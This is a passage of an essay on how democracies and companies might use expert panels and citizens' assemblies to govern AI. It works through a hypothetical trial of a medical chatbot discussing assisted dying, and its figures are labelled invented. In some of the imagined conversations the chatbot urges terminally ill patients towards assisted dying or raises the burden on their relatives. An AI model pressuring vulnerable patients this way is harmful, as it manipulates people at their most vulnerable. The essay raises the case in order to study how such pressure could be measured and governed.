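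In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but argues that this doesn't give them a right to rule. He calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People who want experts to decide often compare politics to medicine, where a vote on a patient's treatment would be absurd. Estlund answers that a doctor's right to treat someone comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise, and that most people have never consented to their government.

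Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one religion is true, so its followers know best how people should live. If knowing best were enough to justify power, they could rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt it. Estlund concludes that a justification for power has to be acceptable to people with a wide range of views, even when some of those views are mistaken. It need not satisfy everyone, and he gives no weight, for example, to the objections of people who think their race has a right to rule others.

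Estlund still cares whether decisions are good. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would be as good as an election, since no one can influence the result and everyone's influence is therefore equal. He prefers the model of a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to get the facts right and people with very different outlooks can accept the procedure.

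The economist Bryan Caplan objected in an online debate that majorities boss people too. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses are legitimate and that his question can have a satisfactory answer. Other critics think his test rules out too much, because reasonable people also object to democracy, so perhaps no form of government would pass.

Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues against expert rule. Obeying an expert helps people only if they find it easier to identify the right expert than to judge the issue for themselves. In a society with deep disagreements, people would have reason to trust different experts, so no single group could claim everyone's obedience. This seems especially true of AI, where outsiders have no agreed credential to help them decide whom to believe.

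An advisory panel gives no orders, so neither argument counts against having one. Both arguments do count against a decision-maker who treats the panel's verdict as final, and against a panel that presents its own values as findings of fact, because in both cases the members are deciding for people who never agreed to let them.

### Christiano's division of labour

In *Rational Deliberation Among Experts and Citizens* (2012), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano describes how a democracy could use experts without letting them rule. Citizens choose society's basic aims, including how to trade one value against another. Legislators bargain over the different sets of aims that citizens voted for, and experts work out how to achieve the aims and what the side effects would be. Christiano thinks citizens remain "in the driver's seat" if everyone else faithfully pursues those aims.

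He divides the work this way because people come to understand their own values and interests in everyday life, but few have time to master economics or virology as well. People's backgrounds also influence which aims they choose more than which scientific theories they accept, so they have more to lose when somebody else chooses their aims.

Experts mainly act as a filter in this system, ruling out policies based on theories that have no substantial support among specialists. Politicians may choose among the rest. Most politicians can't check the science, so Christiano relies on chains of people whose knowledge overlaps. An economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to voters. Each step loses some detail, but rival parties have their own experts, who have every reason to point out a serious mistake.

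Sceptics doubt that voters know enough even to choose aims well. Christiano (2019) replies in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that when a group gains the vote, governments usually start to serve its interests better. He cites research on Black Americans in the South, who lost much of their public funding for education when they lost the vote and regained a significant part of it soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

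The chain of overlapping knowledge is hard to establish for AI because few people outside the companies know enough to check what a developer's researchers tell them. Christiano also warns that when one group funds most of the expertise on a subject, that expertise may come to reflect the group's interests.

### Findings that mix facts and values

Suppose a company offers a medical chatbot to terminally ill patients in a country where assisted dying is legal. The company asks a panel whether the chatbot can discuss assisted dying without pressuring patients.

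That sounds like a question about means, which Christiano would give to experts. But before they can count cases of pressure, they have to decide what pressure is. A chatbot that urges a patient to choose assisted dying is clearly applying it, but it is less clear whether one that mentions, unprompted, how tired the patient's family must be is doing so too. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls statements about things like pressure "mixed claims". They report a cause or a correlation, but defining one of the terms requires a value judgement. She advises stating the judgement openly, finding out whether people dispute it and, if they do, consulting those it affects.

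Mixed findings also make Christiano's division harder to maintain in other ways. Because of inductive risk, deciding how much evidence of pressure is enough already requires experts to weigh one harm against another. Citizens also can't always choose their aims before they see the evidence. Someone might want the chatbot not to mention assisted dying until a patient asks, then change their mind on learning that many patients never ask because they don't know it is legal.

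Christiano lets policymakers act on any theory that has substantial expert support, even if they can't say why it is better than its rivals. That is reasonable for an economic forecast, but with a mixed finding, a company could choose whichever respectable definition of pressure made its product look safe. Elections help little either, because parties offer broad packages of aims and hardly any voter chooses a party for its chatbot policy.

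Separating aims from means is still a good place to start. But on questions like this one, the people who choose the aims and the people who study the means need a way to correct each other, and panel structures differ mainly in how they provide it.

### A technical panel that takes no policy position

The simplest structure is a panel that only reports the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* is the leading example of this approach in AI. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't say which mistake is worse, so governments can weigh the two differently and still use it. This restraint probably made it easier for China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, among others, to nominate people to its advisory panel.

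The report takes no position on policy, but values still affect which subjects it covers. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain that evidence on emerging risks is especially uncertain and that other bodies, including the UN panel, cover broader concerns. These are sensible reasons, but a government worried mainly about discrimination now gets less help from the report.

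A purely technical report can also leave the hardest part of the decision to someone who would rather not explain it. A company could publish the panel's figures and release its product without saying which risks it had decided to accept.

### A panel that sets out options

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes experts who argue for one policy from "honest brokers", who try to widen or at least clarify the choices open to a decision-maker. If a visitor asks where to eat, an advocate recommends one of the local restaurants, while an honest broker provides a guide to all of them. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to experts who claim that science alone requires the policy they favour.

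From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had a body of this type, the Office of Technology Assessment. Its reports typically listed several policies with their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress. This format suits disputes over values because the panel can state what someone would have to believe to prefer each option. People who disagree can then see whether they are arguing about the evidence or about what matters.

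Whoever writes the list of options has a lot of power. Many people favour the middle of three options, so a panel can make its preferred policy look moderate by placing it between two extremes. It can also describe one option's drawbacks more vividly than another's. The best protection is to let supporters of each option write or correct its description.

A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, even though the office offered options rather than recommendations. Critics complained that it was slow and duplicated other bodies' work. An agency that never endorses politicians' positions may also have few defenders when they cut budgets.

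### A mixed commission that proposes a settlement

Sometimes a legislature wants one workable answer. In 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. Its 16 members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

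The Warnock committee recommended in 1984 that researchers should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. It chose roughly that point partly because a structure called the primitive streak appears at about 15 days, after which the embryo can normally no longer split into twins. But biology couldn't show that an embryo matters morally at 15 days and not at 13. The committee set the limit as a number of days partly because everyone could understand it and inspectors could enforce it.

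Parliament argued about the proposal for six years. In 1990 the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research, and the 14-day limit became law. Many other countries adopted the same limit. The committee's mixed membership probably helped, because it could explain the science and also speak for people who were uneasy about it. Even so, three members signed a dissent against research on embryos, and four others objected to creating embryos specially for research.

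Someone who believes that an embryo has a right to life from fertilisation will think a compromise at 14 days is wrong, however balanced the commission's membership. A commission can also make a political bargain look like a scientific discovery. Warnock was fairly open that the committee had to choose a line rather than discover one.

The 14-day limit may also have lasted because it restricted scientists so little. Until 2016 nobody had come close to growing a human embryo for that long. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days, so the limit faces the most pressure now that it would stop research scientists can do.

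### A technical panel paired with a citizens' body

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed an "analytic-deliberative" process in which experts and the public take turns, instead of experts presenting a finished analysis to the public. Interested and affected people help decide what the experts should study, the experts report back, and both groups discuss what the results mean. If the discussion raises a question the experts missed, they do more analysis.

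After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, a citizens' council and the oil shippers disagreed about which tugboats should escort tankers through Alaska's Prince William Sound, and each side relied on its own studies. The two sides later oversaw a joint study with the Coast Guard and state officials, which neither could easily dismiss because both had helped to design it, and the shippers brought in a more powerful tug.

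The council mainly had in mind people with a stake in the decision, whereas recent projects usually choose citizens by lottery. Stakeholders know more about the problem, but they tend to arrive with fixed positions, and the loudest groups may not represent anyone else. A lottery gives a better cross-section of the public, though it may not select anyone the decision would directly affect.

Pairing a body of experts with a body of citizens is slow and expensive, and the two may disagree. The experts should be able to say publicly when a recommendation from the citizens rests on a factual mistake, but they should have no special power to change priorities they merely dislike.

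### What public deliberation on AI has achieved

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains that organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite a random sample of the population and then choose members by lottery from those who volunteer. Members hear from experts, discuss the subject in small groups and write recommendations. Other projects skip some of these steps and only survey people.

The table compares five recent projects on AI. Its details come from The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026), Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

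| Project | Participants and method | Main result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish jury on AI in healthcare, which reported in February 2025 | 24 people, meeting from September to December 2024 | 25 recommendations, including strong legislation | A body of patient groups, scientists and industry ran it, not the government |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 people, four days | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office | A university research centre ran it, not the government |
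| North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, April to June 2026 | 78 people, eight days | An AI chatbot for questions about long-term care, backed by local staff | The state parliament promised a debate and a committee review |
| Forum on AI agents in the US and India, November 2025 | 503 people, online discussions with experts | Caution about medical and financial uses, but more openness with safeguards | Six companies took part and more planned to join the next round |
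| OpenAI's survey on how its models should behave, August 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked answers individually | About 80% agreement with OpenAI's existing rules | OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred some and rejected others |

Few people accept an invitation to spend days discussing AI. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses, and 177 people, about 2.5%, were interested and available. People with university education made up 44% of those who answered the organisers' survey but 49% of these volunteers. Volunteers were also less likely to be on the political right. A weighted lottery partly corrected the political gap and brought the share of graduates down to 37.5%. A lottery cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how strongly people already felt about AI.

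The results on medicine are the most useful for a panel on chatbots. The Irish jurors believed that AI in healthcare should always work alongside humans. Participants in the American and Indian forum were wary of letting AI agents handle high-risk medical tasks, but were more willing if there were safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve each action. Unlike technical tests, a few hours of discussion can evidently show which safeguards would make a risk acceptable to people.

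OpenAI's survey had the clearest effect on a company's rules, but it involved no deliberation. Participants never read the rules. They ranked four answers to each prompt, and an AI model estimated how the same answers would rank under the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't ask participants to weigh one principle against another, and gives the example of judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Its well-being council later raised those same issues about adult mode. The company also didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

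Most of these projects depended on the goodwill of whoever received the results. The Swiss participants presented their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports what the public wanted from AI agents but names no product that changed as a result. Cohere, another of the companies involved, said the findings underscored the importance of work it was already doing. Governments have done little better with ordinary public comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and concluded that policymakers were neither listening nor responding to people's concerns.

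Germany's example is more promising because the state parliament called for the assembly and committed its members to debating the results. This commitment doesn't oblige anyone to build the care chatbot, but it makes the proposals harder to ignore. An Irish parliamentary committee has also recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

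It is hard to tell how much deliberation changes people's minds, since their views may shift anyway as AI advances. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a 2025 exercise on Colorado's AI law that addressed this by comparing 254 participants with control groups totalling 340 people. More projects should use control groups in this way.

None of these projects paired citizens with a technical panel that was assessing a particular AI system. One of five designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) comes close, because regional panels of the public would contribute to scientific reports. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make public deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue, to which the UN's scientific panel reports. The evidence for pairing citizens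 with technical panels therefore comes mostly from environmental disputes and from assemblies that worked alone.

### The chatbot and assisted dying

Suppose the company with the medical chatbot has run a trial with 1,000 terminally ill patients. Half used a version that declined to discuss assisted dying and referred them to a doctor, and the other half used a version that answered their questions about it. All the figures are invented.

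| Result | Chatbot declined | Chatbot answered |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who could correctly describe their options afterwards | 45% | 75% |
| Patients who formally requested assisted dying | 15 of 500 (3%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |

Reviewers also read 200 conversations with the version that answered. In two of them, the chatbot urged the patient towards assisted dying. In 12 others, it brought up the burden on relatives without prompting. The rate of pressure is therefore 1% under a narrow definition and 7% under a broad one.

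A technical panel would publish these results and explain how uncertain they are. Requests rose by two percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the trial can't rule out that the chatbot made no difference. The panel would also report both rates of pressure. It would not say whether ten more requests were a harm, because they might come from patients who had learned their rights or from patients the chatbot had influenced.

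An options panel would add three policies and what each assumes:

- The chatbot declines to discuss the subject. This assumes that wrongly influencing one patient is much worse than leaving many uninformed.
- It answers when a patient asks. This assumes that patients who want to know will ask, and that a neutral answer doesn't encourage them.
- It raises the subject with anyone who might qualify. This assumes that patients should hear about every legal option, and that they won't take the information as a suggestion.

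The trial didn't test the last of these, and the panel would have to say so. Doctors disagree about it. New Zealand's law forbids health professionals from raising assisted dying first, while an association of Canadian clinicians who provide it has advised raising it with patients who might be eligible.

A mixed commission would recommend one policy, which might be that the chatbot should answer questions about the subject but never raise it. The policy might also say that the chatbot should never mention the burden on relatives in these conversations and should always offer contact with a palliative care team. Like the 14-day limit, the rule against raising the subject would be easy to enforce, because anyone with the transcript could check it. But it would not help patients who don't know what to ask.

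With paired bodies, the technical panel would present its results to, say, 60 citizens chosen by lottery. They might ask whether the patients who requested assisted dying were depressed, or whether they had been offered good pain relief. If the trial hadn't recorded this, the panel would have to find out before the citizens made their recommendation. The final report would contain the panel's findings, the citizens' recommendation, their votes and the minority's reasons.

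Citizens can deal with a subject as difficult as the end of life. In France, 184 people chosen by lottery discussed it from December 2022 to April 2023, after the national ethics committee had published its opinion. About three-quarters favoured allowing some form of assisted dying, and the group's report also presented the opponents' arguments. The government introduced a bill in 2024.

| Structure | Who makes the value choice? | How could an opponent contest it? |
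|---|---|---|
| Technical panel | The company, perhaps without explaining it | Challenge the data, then press the company for its reasons |
| Options panel | The company, from a published list | Show that the list omits an option or misstates an assumption |
| Mixed commission | The commission proposes and the company decides | Challenge the balance of members or the logic of the compromise |
| Paired bodies | The citizens propose and the company decides | Challenge the lottery, the witnesses or the briefing material |

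A palliative care doctor who believes assisted dying is always wrong could accept every figure in the technical report and still oppose the company's decision, and she might never learn why the company made it. An options panel would at least state her position fairly. On a commission, she could sign a dissent. With paired bodies, she could give evidence to people with no stake in the product and then see how many she had persuaded. She would probably still think the result was wrong, but she would have less reason to call the process rigged.

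In all four structures the company makes the final decision, so Estlund's question applies to the company too. The company can't convincingly claim that patients consent by choosing to use the chatbot unless they know how it will treat assisted dying. The law should also settle as much as it can. Where a legislature has said who may raise assisted dying with a patient, a company has no good reason to let its chatbot raise it when a doctor may not.

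Paired bodies look best for this case because the rule would affect many vulnerable people, the disagreement is mainly about values, and the company does not have to decide within weeks. For a more urgent question, an options panel could do much of the same work faster. A technical panel is enough once the policy exists and the company only needs to know whether a new model follows it.

A group of 60 citizens chosen by lottery might include nobody who is terminally ill or severely disabled, and some disability organisations fear that assisted dying puts pressure on disabled people in particular. The company would therefore have to make sure that the citizens hear from these groups directly. The citizens also can't speak for people in other countries, so a company that operates in ten countries shouldn't apply one assembly's answer to all of them.

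### Clauses for the charter

The company should put these arrangements in the panel's charter, its founding document, before anyone sees the trial results. The case suggests nine clauses:

1. The mandate lists every question and labels it as factual, as a value choice or as a mixture of the two.
2. Before the trial starts, the technical panel publishes its definition of pressure and at least one rival definition from a critic. It reports the results under each.
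3. The charter names who makes each value choice. The technical panel may explain what a choice would lead to, but may not vote on it.
4. The final report includes at least three options, and a supporter of each one checks its description.
5. An independent organiser chooses the citizens by lottery from the country where the policy will apply. The organiser, not the company, chooses the witnesses, who must include terminally ill patients, disabled people, palliative care doctors, and both supporters and opponents of assisted dying.
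6. The citizens may send questions back to the technical panel, and the company pays for any further research within a budget set in advance.
7. Both bodies publish their reports on a fixed date, with vote counts and any minority report. The company may remove patients' personal details but nothing else.
8. The company replies publicly within 60 days. If it rejects a recommendation, it says whether it disputes the evidence or the values.
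9. The policy expires after two years unless the company renews it in public. Anyone may report an error before then, and the technical panel must answer if the error could change the result.
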